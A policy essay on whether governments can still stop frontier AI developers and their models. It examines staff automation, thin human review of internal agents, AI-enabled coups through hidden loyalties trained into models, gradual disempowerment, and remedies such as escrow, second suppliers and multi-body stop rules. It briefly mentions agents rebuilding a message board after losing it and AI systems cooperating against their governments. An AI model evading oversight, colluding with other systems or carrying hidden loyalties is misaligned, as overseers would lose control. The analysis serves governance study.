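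The waiting period could preserve a leader's advantage or reduce it, depending on what triggers it. Suppose one company is 120 days ahead of its nearest rival and the law imposes a 75-day wait. If every company has to wait whenever it significantly improves on its own previous model, both are delayed by 75 days and the gap stays at 120. If only a model that beats everyone else's triggers the wait, only the leader is delayed and the gap shrinks to 45 days. Anthropic's support for the second version would be fairly strong evidence of restraint, at least while it believed it was ahead. A company that had fallen behind would have a selfish reason to prefer that version.

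Critics also question whether the evaluators would be independent. Sacks calls METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", and Townhall's column traces money from Anthropic investors to groups that campaign for AI regulation. Such links are common in a small field, and they don't show that METR's findings are wrong. But Anthropic could easily answer the objection by supporting a law that has a public agency choose the evaluators and bars companies from deciding who receives their fees.

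Large companies do not all want a new regulator, which somewhat weakens the simple claim that they are trying to capture regulation. When Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers, Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea. But Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart, who do not share Zuckerberg's view, argue that the stockbrokers' body works only because a government agency supervises it and Congress wrote the laws it enforces. If a company supported the industry body but opposed having a government agency supervise it, critics would have good evidence that the company was seeking capture.

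A company can support a good law for selfish reasons. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists favoured closing liquor shops on Sundays for moral reasons, while bootleggers favoured it because they sold illegal alcohol. The motives of a law's supporters matter more once it is in force, because a developer that wanted protection from competitors will fight the first order that stops one of its own models. Anthropic says it would accept such orders, but no agency has yet had the power that Amodei proposes.

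## How more capable AI would change who can be stopped

A chief executive who wants to defy an order to halt a model needs engineers to keep it running and lawyers to defend the company. If the dispute gets bad enough, police officers also have to choose whose instructions to follow. Any of these people can refuse to help, but a refusal would matter much less if AI did their work. Such AI could also leave a government relying on one company for its defence, or public institutions with little reason to serve the public. Much of this is speculation, but evidence from 2026 already bears on some of the premises.

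### Fewer people who can refuse

Large projects have always needed many people willing to go along with them. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to *Extreme power concentration*, an article by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. A leader who can use AI systems instead does not need to win their cooperation. Such a leader could also do without the cooperation of officials who would delay an unlawful instruction, or soldiers who would refuse to fire on a crowd.

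More capable AI favours whoever controls the AI systems, who may not be the chief executive. In 2023 OpenAI's directors reversed their firing of Sam Altman because the company could not run without its staff, most of whom were threatening to leave. If AI agents had been able to do most of the work, the directors might have let the staff leave and kept Altman out.

AI developers have automated much of their own work. Claude's share of the code added to Anthropic's codebase rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80 per cent in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that by August Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises.

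Anthropic produced these figures about itself, and outsiders cannot easily check them. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard way to measure this and that using AI to assess AI's work carries risks. It also found no area of its research in which Claude worked without human involvement.

Partial automation may even give the remaining staff more leverage for a while. Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. If the median estimate was right, 100 researchers who stopped work would withhold as much output as 400 researchers produced without AI. They would have this extra leverage only while the AI agents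 needed their guidance.

An experiment that Anthropic published in April suggests that AI agents need people less for some parts of research than for others. The research problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured progress as the share closed of the gap between the weaker model's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

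Agents therefore seem to be improving faster at carrying out research than at choosing what to research. A developer with such agents could do without many junior staff but would still need its senior researchers. A staff threat to quit would then depend on fewer people, whom a chief executive could more easily persuade or pay off.

Most other organisations are further behind. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Microsoft's chief executive had put AI's share of the company's code at about 30 per cent in April 2025, and that a study of public code had found a similar share in the United States. These figures are old, but programming is easier to automate than policing or fighting. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare. The evidence that AI can replace the people who might refuse is therefore much stronger for AI developers than for armies.

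The AI systems would also have to obey orders that people would have refused. Claude has turned down some tasks from government users, so developers could presumably train agents to reject unlawful orders. But whoever controls the training could remove that resistance from every copy at once, whereas a leader has to persuade or replace human staff one by one.

Automation could free a chief executive from the threat of a staff revolt, but it could also make the company easier for a government to seize. A government that seized SpaceX would still need its engineers, whereas it would need far fewer cooperative employees to run a mostly automated AI developer.

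### What outsiders would no longer see

Employees are also one of the main sources of information for outsiders about what a company is doing. Much of the public record of Altman's dismissal comes from people who worked at OpenAI and later testified. Engineers, lawyers and salespeople talk to friends at other companies, and a few go to journalists or regulators. A company that replaced them with agents would have fewer potential whistleblowers, and it might also use agents to write its incident reports.

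At Anthropic, people already see little of the work AI agents do. In August, about 30,000 agents were active at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked their actions in advance and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people look at about 50 of them. Business Today reports that this system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand. At that rate, people see roughly one transcript in every one to two million.

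This may be good monitoring, since companies don't ask managers to read every email their staff send. But an employee who relied on it would learn only about problems the automated reviewers recognised.

Outsiders could also see more than before. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations the kind of access that METR's researchers already have. An evaluator with an independent AI auditor could search far more records than any whistleblower could. Much would depend on who had trained the auditor and who could switch it off.

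### When a developer is the only defence against its own AI

People who defend against AI-assisted attacks increasingly need AI themselves. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence compares them to police officers, who need cars to catch criminals who drive. Computer security provides some evidence for this. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software in its first weeks of defensive use, and that fixing them fast enough became harder than finding them.

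A government that needs AI for its defence doesn't depend on any one developer as long as several sell models of similar quality. The post argues that this could change once AI greatly speeds up AI research, because the leading company's models might then improve so quickly that a lead of a few months would put them far ahead of everyone else's. People might then have to rely entirely on the leading model, such as Claude, to protect them from that same model.

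A rough calculation shows how a constant lead in time could become a much larger lead in ability. Anthropic says that the length of task AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader, three months behind:

| How often task length doubles | How much longer the leader's tasks are |
|---|---|
| Every four months, roughly as now | 1.7 times |
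| Every month | 8 times |
| Every two weeks | About 90 times |

Task length is a crude measure of power, and nobody has observed the two faster rates. If they did occur, the leading company could train its models to favour its own interests and then sell them to the army and police. Or it could keep the best models to itself and use them to develop weapons.

Competition between developers is currently very close. In March 2026, four companies were within 25 points of one another in a ranking based on users' votes, according to Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2026). Anthropic had 1,503 points, OpenAI 1,481 and the Chinese company DeepSeek 1,424. Under the usual formula for such ratings, users would prefer Anthropic's best model to OpenAI's about 53 per cent of the time, and to DeepSeek's about 61 per cent.

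These votes show that ordinary users can easily switch suppliers. They are weaker evidence about national defence, because most users do not judge models on hacking or weapons research. The ranking also leaves out models that a company keeps for itself, as Anthropic did for months with Mythos. A company far ahead of its rivals might therefore look no stronger in public.

Open-weight models offer another fallback. Stanford HAI put the best of them 3.3 per cent behind the best closed model in March 2026, up from 0.5 per cent in August 2024. Even if that is a lag of only a few months, its importance depends on the job. A ministry that drafts letters with an open model would hardly notice the lag, but a hospital that relies on one for defence might if its attackers had a newer model, since the strongest closed models did far better than Kimi K3 in the simulated network attack. If AI began to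 improve at the fastest rate in the table, a three-month lag would leave the hospital's defences far out of date.

A government also has advantages that do not depend on having the best AI. It commands police and soldiers, and it can cut off a data centre's electricity or occupy its land. A company whose AI designed a new weapon would still need a factory to make it. Anthropic itself thinks shortages of chips or electricity might limit AI progress, which would also slow a company trying to pull ahead.

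A company would probably also need a long time to grow rich enough to ignore governments. No company today earns 1 per cent of world output, according to 80,000 Hours. One that did, and that grew by 50 per cent a year while the rest of the world economy grew by 3 per cent, would need about 12 years to reach half. Officials would have plenty of time to notice, but they might become less willing to act each year as more hospitals and tax offices came to rely on the company.

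A developer is therefore unlikely to overpower a large state determined to stop it, unless AI research suddenly accelerates. The more realistic danger is that the state delays until its police and army depend on the developer's models. Cutting power to the data centres would then disable the forces the government had hoped to use against the developer.

### How a small group could use AI to take over a state

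An army protects a government only if its soldiers follow the government's orders. A coup normally needs some soldiers to join in and others to stand aside, so plotters have to persuade a lot of people. In 2025 the researchers Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned that AI could let a small group seize power with much less human help.

80,000 Hours describes several ways this could happen. A head of government might have military AI systems built to obey him personally instead of the law. A developer's leaders might secretly train systems to serve them, and those systems could pass on the hidden loyalty when helping to train their successors. Or a group with much better hacking tools might take over another country's military systems or switch them off.

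All of these routes require an army that relies heavily on autonomous systems, and human soldiers who are too few or too hesitant to resist. Nothing in the 2026 evidence suggests that a large democracy is close to meeting both conditions, and coups in mature democracies have been extremely rare. But armies might adopt autonomous weapons quickly if they feared an enemy would do so first.

Hidden loyalties in an AI model would be hard to rule out. Government lawyers feared that Anthropic might tamper with Claude, but they conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than other models, so an army that switched suppliers would face the same uncertainty.

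Plotters would also face the risk that the AI has aims of its own. A group that took power with AI and very little human help would have few people left to stop the AI. This might deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one could end up handing the country to a system that nobody controlled.

### Institutions that no longer need people

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people partly because they need people. A government wants educated, healthy citizens because they work, pay taxes and join the army. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI did most of the work, these reasons would weaken even if every election took place on schedule.

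Emerson's theory leads to the same conclusion, because citizens lose power over a government that can get labour and money elsewhere. If taxes on wages provide 60 per cent of a government's revenue, a month-long strike that halves wages costs it 30 per cent of that month's revenue. If taxes on AI companies have replaced most of that money and taxes on wages provide only 6 per cent, the same strike costs it 3 per cent.

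The argument has four main premises:

1. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in nearly every kind of work.
2. Competition forces companies and countries to use it, because those that hold back fall behind.
3. Institutions treat people well largely because they need their work and cooperation.
4. People cannot use votes, laws or protests to make up for the power they lose.

Current evidence, which bears most directly on the first two premises, is mixed. Anthropic's figures show rapid automation at one very unusual company, but most of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed had seen no effect from AI on employment or productivity. Kulveit and colleagues note that workers have received about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, despite enormous changes in technology. They expect AI to be different because it could also do the new jobs that people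 have always moved into.

Researchers disagree widely about when this might happen. In a survey that 80,000 Hours cites, leading AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that AI will be able to do all human tasks by 2047, but the same chance that all human occupations will be automated by 2116. The two questions sound nearly identical, so the 69-year gap suggests neither date is very reliable. Slow adoption would at least give governments time to respond.

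To support the third premise, Kulveit and colleagues cite "rentier states", whose governments rely on oil or similar income and can therefore ignore their citizens. Norway is a counterexample. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one through decades of large oil revenues, so strong institutions may survive when a government becomes less dependent on taxpayers. Pensioners are another reason to doubt the premise. They mostly do not work or fight, yet politicians in many democracies seek their support because they vote.

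However, Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its schools, courts and army, and pensioners live in countries that need their children and grandchildren. Neither example shows how a government would behave if it hardly needed anyone. Kulveit and colleagues also expect politicians to rely on AI to draft laws and advise on them. Voters would still formally choose their government, but the people they elected might understand too little to change what it did.

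### Would people resist in time?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios show society drifting towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He says that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the problem worse, although people who notice a threat usually organise against it. He adds, borrowing an image from the historian Alex Roland, that technology may open a door but people decide whether to go through it.

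He expects the anticipation of powerful AI to cause upheaval before the AI itself does. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Workers who expect to lose their jobs might similarly strike, or elect a government that restricts AI, while companies still need them.

American politics in 2026 partly supports this objection, since much of the public and even leading developers wanted stricter rules. But Congress had not passed any by early December, so this pressure has not yet changed much.

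Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI companies would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would help them grow further. They do not claim that this would go unnoticed. A country that held back on AI might also lose ground to one that did not. Their argument is easier to reconcile with Jedlička's than it looks, because opposition might well succeed while people still do most of the work, and fail once they can no longer disrupt anything by stopping work.

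### When the AI system itself is too costly to switch off

An AI system might also become an actor that nobody can stop without causing serious harm. Suppose a group of hospitals lets a model read scans, order drugs and schedule operations, and over ten years lets go of the staff who used to do this. The managers then find that the model makes errors they cannot accept. The developer is willing to withdraw it and the regulator wants it gone, but patients would die before the hospitals could replace it. The model could therefore stay in use even if it had no goals and did nothing to resist being withdrawn.

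*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "enfeeblement" for people's growing dependence on AI for mental work they once did themselves. Enfeeblement can greatly lengthen replacement time. In the earlier example, replacement took six months, and the authority could act against a supplier serving up to 26 agencies. If the agencies had to hire and train people, and replacement took 24 months, the authority could act only against a supplier serving six or fewer.

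Remedies that work against a company may not fix a fault in its model. A new owner would inherit the same model, and a fine would not correct it. A second supplier would help only if its model did not have the same fault. Planned Obsolescence predicts that developers will train their systems in broadly similar ways, so models from rival companies could fail in the same situation.

Armies might find it hardest to switch their systems off. If two hostile countries each relied on AI to defend against the other's AI, neither could safely switch its own off first, even if both governments distrusted their own systems. The post adds that the systems might cooperate against both governments if their aims differed from what their makers intended. The message board that OpenAI's agents set up in 2026 gives some reason to take this seriously. But those agents all came from one company, and cooperation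 between rival armies' systems would be a much bigger step.

Developers can still switch off their own models, as Anthropic did in June 2026, when customers could fall back on older versions. A developer that distrusted all its models would have a harder choice, because switching them all off would also disable the AI that monitors its agents, which is its main tool for finding out what they had done.

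## Measures that preserve the power to stop

A hospital that has laid off its radiologists cannot hire them back in a week, so it has to prepare for losing an AI supplier while that supplier is still working normally. The preparation costs money every year and looks wasted when nothing goes wrong. Banks and railways prepare anyway, mostly because governments made them after an earlier failure. Their experience is the best evidence on what might work for AI, though hardly anyone has tried these measures on a frontier developer.

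### A second supplier that can take over

A ministry can shorten replacement time by buying from two suppliers and continuing to use both. It still has to be able to move its data, its links to other software and the written instructions it gives the model. The instructions may be the hardest to move, because wording that works with one model can fail with another. The ministry could keep 2,000 old cases with known correct answers and test any possible replacement on them, which would show within days whether the new model was good enough.

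The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms since January 2025. It requires banks' and insurers' contracts with technology suppliers to cover data portability, termination, business continuity and inspection, according to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA*. Firms must also write and test an exit plan for critical functions. The EU's Data Act gives cloud customers in all industries a right to switch providers, and is due to end most switching charges in January 2027.

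An untested exit plan is weak evidence that a ministry could switch suppliers. For years, Netflix has deliberately switched off some of its own servers during working hours, so that its engineers find weak points while they are at their desks. A ministry could send 5 per cent of its cases to the second supplier every day, and all of them for one day each quarter. These tests would also let officials measure how long it takes to replace the main supplier, rather than estimate it.

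Early results from DORA are mildly encouraging. Financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, and suppliers' failures caused about 29 per cent of them, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. Two-thirds of the incidents caused little or no disruption. But this was the first such report, so there is no earlier year for comparison, and most outages presumably end before anyone needs a new supplier. A Google Cloud outage in October 2026 affected several European firms for hours, and a Microsoft outage in November lasted 24 hours, according to Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*. A bank can survive a day's outage by waiting, but waiting would not help if a regulator had permanently closed the supplier.

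Two suppliers can also fail together if they share a cloud provider. Suppose two developers each have a 2 per cent chance of failing in a crisis, for unrelated reasons. The chance of losing both is 0.04 per cent. If both run on one cloud that has a 1 per cent chance of failing, that chance rises to about 1.04 per cent, 26 times as high. The second contract still helps, since a single developer on that cloud would have about a 3 per cent chance of failing, but it protects the ministry far less than the ministry probably thinks.

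Buyers can avoid models that share a cloud by asking where each one runs before they sign, but they can't avoid a shared chip maker, because TSMC makes nearly all the advanced processors that Western developers use. The shared chip maker is a less urgent problem than a shared cloud. If TSMC's factories closed, developers would struggle to grow, but the chips already in data centres would keep working.

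A lack of spare capacity could be a bigger obstacle. If a regulator closed a developer that handled half of a country's AI work, and its rivals handled the other half while running at 90 per cent of capacity, they could take on only about 11 per cent of its work. But the closure would also idle the chips the developer had been using, and rivals could rent these if the chips' owners were free to reassign them. A government could therefore require contracts for computing capacity to allow reassignment during a lawful stop.

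### A fallback that no company can withdraw

A government can also keep an open-weight model running on its own computers. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes public AI infrastructure so that states and citizens have some AI that companies do not control. Marciniak also wants public computing, because university researchers cannot easily check a company's claims if they depend on that company for their equipment.

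The fallback can be weaker than the best commercial models and do only part of their work. If only a fifth of a ministry's AI tasks are urgent, a system a fifth of the size would be enough, provided the ministry has decided in advance which tasks are urgent. The fallback is most likely to fail through neglect, because staff will not know how to use a system that has sat untouched for three years. The ministry should probably give it some routine work every week.

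A more serious drawback is that nobody can recall an open-weight model. If a regulator discovers that the fallback helps people build weapons, it can tell its own agencies to delete their copies, but others will keep theirs. Rosenbacke and colleagues also point out that a supervisor working at one company cannot oversee an open model, because anyone may be running a copy. So although open weights make the developer easier to stop, they make the model itself impossible to stop. A government can avoid this by paying to run its own copy of a closed model. The Pentagon did this with Claude, and Anthropic could not switch off that copy after delivery.

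### Keeping the service without its owner

Officials would find it easier to act against a company if its service could continue under another operator. In banking, resolution plans serve this purpose. After 2008, American law required large banks to explain in these plans how the authorities could wind them up without a panic. Regulators check the plans, and in April 2016 they rejected those of five large banks as not credible.

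An AI developer's plan would have to identify the customers who could not cope with an interruption and the staff and data centres that serve them, and set aside enough money to maintain the service until a new operator took over. This reserve should be affordable. At the rates Anthropic reported for the second quarter of 2026, three months of computing for customers would cost roughly $1.9 billion, a small fraction of its cash and credit.

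Officials may not trust a resolution plan when they need it. Swiss authorities had one ready for Credit Suisse in March 2023 but arranged a sale to its rival UBS instead, partly because ministers feared that using the plan would set off an international crisis.

Step-in rights let a public body temporarily take over a service. In June 2018, the British government took over the main railway line between London and Edinburgh from a private operator that was losing money. Mostly the same staff kept running the same trains, which was possible because the operator leased its trains and did not own the track. AI developers also lease much of their computing, which would help a new operator, but that operator would also need the model.

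Escrow could keep AI models available if their developer went bankrupt or refused service. The developer would deposit each model's weights, the software that runs them and the operating instructions with an independent agent, who would release them to a chosen operator in either case. Business customers have long made such arrangements for ordinary software. The agent would need to start each model from the deposit at least once, because otherwise an incomplete deposit might go unnoticed until somebody needed it.

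Each escrow deposit creates another copy that could be stolen. Belfield (2024) reported in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no AI company's security was then likely to stop cybercrime syndicates or malicious insiders. An escrow agent would need much better security than that, and could split the decryption key with a regulator so that neither could open the deposit alone.

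These fallbacks work against different problems:

| Problem | Second supplier | Model in escrow | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer goes bankrupt | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| A regulator halts training, and the developer threatens to withdraw its existing models | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| A regulator withdraws a dangerous model | Helps if its model is free of the fault | No help | Helps if it is free of the fault |
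| The cloud provider fails | Helps only if it uses another cloud | Needs another data centre | Needs another data centre |
| A foreign government cuts off access | Helps if that government has no power over it | Helps if the deposit and the chips are at home | Helps if the chips are at home |

Escrow is useful mainly because it lets an authority punish a company or halt its training while customers keep the models they already have. It does not help when the model itself is faulty.

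### Critical suppliers to banks

A bank can test its own plan for leaving a provider, but it cannot know how many other banks would be leaving at the same time. Under DORA, financial firms must give supervisors a register of their technology contracts, which lets supervisors count how many firms depend on each provider. Nobody made this count in the example of the 27 agencies. In 2025, supervisors used the registers to name 19 critical providers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

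Britain has a similar regime for what it calls critical third parties. The Treasury designates them, and the Bank of England and two other regulators oversee them. In July 2026 the Treasury designated the first four, the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle (National Law Review, *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*). They must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents (Verdict, *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience*, 2026). By mid-November there were nine, including BlackRock and Bloomberg (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026).

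Neither list included a specialist AI developer in early December. The official who directs DORA oversight told Reuters that such companies would probably qualify in future and were interested in joining. A parliamentary committee has said that Britain may need to designate some too, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*. A developer might welcome designation because it would reassure banks. Lenders might also take it as a sign that the government would rescue the company.

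Both regimes are better at preventing outages than at stopping anyone. British oversight covers only the services a provider sells to the financial sector, so it would not cover a dangerous training run. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report that European regulators' control over cloud providers may be limited even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries. An order to a subsidiary in Luxembourg may achieve little if the engineers who must carry it out are in Seattle.

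The strongest sanction in each regime is to cut a provider off from its financial customers. Officials would hesitate to use it against Amazon for the same reason the authority in the example hesitates at the 27th agency. The Bank of England's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026) stresses that financial firms remain responsible for their own contingency planning. This is sensible because the sanction is credible only if banks can manage without the provider.

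### Making sure an order is carried out

A working fallback makes stopping a system tolerable, but someone still has to give the order and others have to obey it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every developer to say publicly who can stop a system. A proper answer would include a person's name, the date the arrangement began, a number that outsiders can check, and a stop that someone has used or tested. They would rather read "we have not yet stopped anything" than a description of a process.

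The proposal would also protect people who object. At Toyota, any worker can pull a cord that stops the production line, and nobody may punish them for it. A researcher who doubts a safety test would need the same protection, so the proposal would keep objectors' names out of the public record, while naming anyone who overrules an objection.

The proposed outside supervisor would have more power than the evaluators Anthropic has admitted to its offices. All participating developers would pay into a common fund, so no company would pay the people checking it. A concern would go first to a named senior manager, then to the board and then to an independent body, with a deadline at each step. The supervisor could block a short list of actions: starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain level of ability, or letting agents work outside a closed test environment.

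A supervisor's power to stop AI developers could start with a contract and become law later. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks examined one another through their clearing house and expelled members that failed. But a developer could withdraw from the contract or move its work abroad when a stop would be expensive, which is when the contract matters most. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that investors, insurers and cloud providers refuse to deal with developers that have no supervisor, and that the requirement to stop take effect only after a set number of developers have signed. If that number were four, the first to sign would not have to slow down until three rivals had also signed.

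Supervision has often failed when the supervisor depended on the company. Arthur Andersen earned millions from Enron while approving its accounts, and both collapsed. American regulators let Boeing check much of its own work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. An AI supervisor would have a similar problem even with its own budget, because most people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer or might want to.

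Fear of blame can also make people too cautious or not cautious enough. A supervisor who expects criticism only for acting will wait, and one who expects it only for failing to act will stop harmless projects. The paper proposes judging decisions by what people knew at the time, and recording and reviewing decisions not to act. This might have put some pressure on FINMA in the years before Credit Suisse failed, but it would not prevent a stop from interrupting hospitals and tax offices.

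Regular tests would show whether a stop works. Four times a year, the supervisor could pick a training run without warning and time how long the company took to halt it. The supervisor should check again a week later, since OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board within days of losing it. Halting a model that customers are using would be harder to rehearse, but the supervisor could rehearse it one region at a time, after customers there had prepared.

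The evidence for this design consists of analogies. The paper lists fifty older mechanisms, from juries to bank supervision, chosen because they fit its argument, and its authors accept that none of this proves the proposal would work. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend. Still, publishing the names and the test results would be a small burden for a developer, so it seems worth trying even on weak evidence.

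### Capping reliance and separating companies

Governments could also prevent too many people from depending on one company. International banking rules generally limit a bank's exposure to any one borrower to 25 per cent of its core capital. Electricity grid operators keep enough power in reserve to cover the loss of their largest generator. The electricity rule is probably the better model for AI, because it limits reliance on any one supplier to what the others could replace.

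In the earlier example, a cap of 26 agencies would preserve the authority's threat. A 27th agency could join if the whole group first cut replacement time from six months to five, which would raise the cap to 31. The cap would therefore give agencies a reason to rehearse switching.

Caps have drawbacks. Some agencies would have to use a worse or more expensive model, and the Space Force's experience with ULA shows that a second supplier can fail just when the first becomes indispensable. A developer could also avoid the cap by selling through contractors, so officials would need to count purchases by underlying model rather than by seller.

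Structural separation prevents one company from owning two parts of a supply chain, such as a cloud service and an AI developer that uses it. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), two legal scholars, would apply this old tool of utility regulation to AI, together with rules on fair access and interoperability. In *It's Not Too Late to Stop the Monopolization of AI*, von Thun and Hanley argue that governments can already split up the largest technology companies or make them offer everyone fair access to their infrastructure.

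The 1984 breakup of the American telephone company AT&T is an encouraging precedent. AT&T gave up its local networks, which had favoured its own long-distance service. Over the next decade or so, its share of the long-distance market fell from about 90 per cent to roughly half, and customers gained real alternatives. But market power can concentrate again elsewhere. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* notes that Google and Facebook grew on an open internet and later built closed systems.

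If Amazon and Google had to sell their stakes in Anthropic, they would lose less from an order to halt it and might resist the order less. They would still lose something, because Anthropic would owe them over $220 billion for computing regardless of who owned its shares. Without the stakes, they might also be less patient with Anthropic if it chose to slow down.

A milder option is to regulate how developers treat those who depend on them. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, propose forbidding developers to discriminate unjustly in price, speed or quality against companies that build products on their models. Such a rule might have protected Windsurf. It would need a safety exception, because otherwise a developer might have to keep serving a customer it had good reason to cut off.

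### Who could stop the state?

All these measures also make it easier for a government to stop a developer for a bad reason, because dependence on a company can protect it from unjust orders as well as justified ones. The Pentagon could punish Anthropic partly because other companies were ready to take its place. If every agency could change models in a day, a president could shut down a critic's company without interrupting benefit payments.

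Government dependence on AI developers is a poor safeguard. It protects large companies from being stopped whether or not they deserve protection, does nothing for small ones, and leaves decisions about dangerous models to executives whom nobody elected. A better safeguard is to make stopping a developer less disruptive for the public while requiring several institutions to agree before a stop can last.

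How many should have to agree? Suppose three bodies judge each proposed stop independently, and each would approve 90 per cent of justified stops and 20 per cent of abusive ones:

| Rule | Justified stops approved | Abusive stops approved |
|---|---|---|
| One particular body decides | 90% | 20% |
| Any one of the three can order a stop | 99.9% | 49% |
| Any two must agree | 97% | 10% |
| All three must agree | 73% | 0.8% |

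Requiring all three bodies to agree prevents nearly all abuse but blocks more than a quarter of justified stops. Requiring two to agree prevents more abuse and blocks fewer justified stops than relying on a single body. The rules can also be combined, so that any one body could order a three-day stop but two would have to agree to extend it. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly propose a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend, with a fast appeal and a published reason for every override.

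The figures hold only if the three bodies are independent. If one president appoints and can dismiss the heads of all three, the bodies may act as one, much as two suppliers that use the same cloud provider can fail together.

Courts are an obvious choice for one of the three because judges are harder to dismiss. In American federal courts, an emergency order issued without hearing the other side generally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. A similar limit on AI stops would force officials to produce evidence quickly. Anthropic waited 27 days for Judge Lin's preliminary order in 2026, which could be too long for a company whose suppliers are deciding whether to abandon it. Judges would also need technical help, which independent auditors could provide by reporting whether a model had crossed the legal threshold and leaving the decision to the court.

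Legislatures could define that threshold and make the power expire. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues recommend sunset clauses for emergency uses of AI by the state, review boards that can revoke permission, and oversight bodies that can compel testimony. They would also let local communities refuse some uses of AI, which limits what a government can impose as well as what it can stop. They warn that the number of committees can grow while decisions are delayed.

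Sunset clauses are weak if the person who holds the power can renew it. American presidents have renewed a national emergency over Iran every year since 1979, and Congress usually needs two-thirds of both chambers to end an emergency that the president wants to keep. An order stopping an AI developer should therefore expire unless the legislature votes to continue it.

Allied states could share the authority as well. Belfield proposes an international agency that would check how each country regulates frontier AI, and an agreement that only countries passing the check could import advanced chips. A government that secretly exempted its favourite developer could lose its supply of chips. He thinks the agreement could be enforced because few companies make the chips. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has between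 6 and 59 manufacturers.

The plan would give the United States and a few allies great power over everyone else, and Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build. He wrote in 2024, before the Trump administration revoked the order on AI safety that he hoped to extend. Allies have had reason to doubt American assurances since June 2026, when they lost access to Anthropic's newest models without warning. They might ask for a rule that no member can cut off another's customers without notice, or without the consent of a majority.

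Belfield's most ambitious proposal is for the United States, its allies and AI companies to train frontier models in one joint project. Several governments would decide together whether to halt it, and no company could use its rivals' progress as a reason to continue. But the project would eventually absorb competing projects, so hospitals and ministries would have no second frontier supplier if its members decided to stop.
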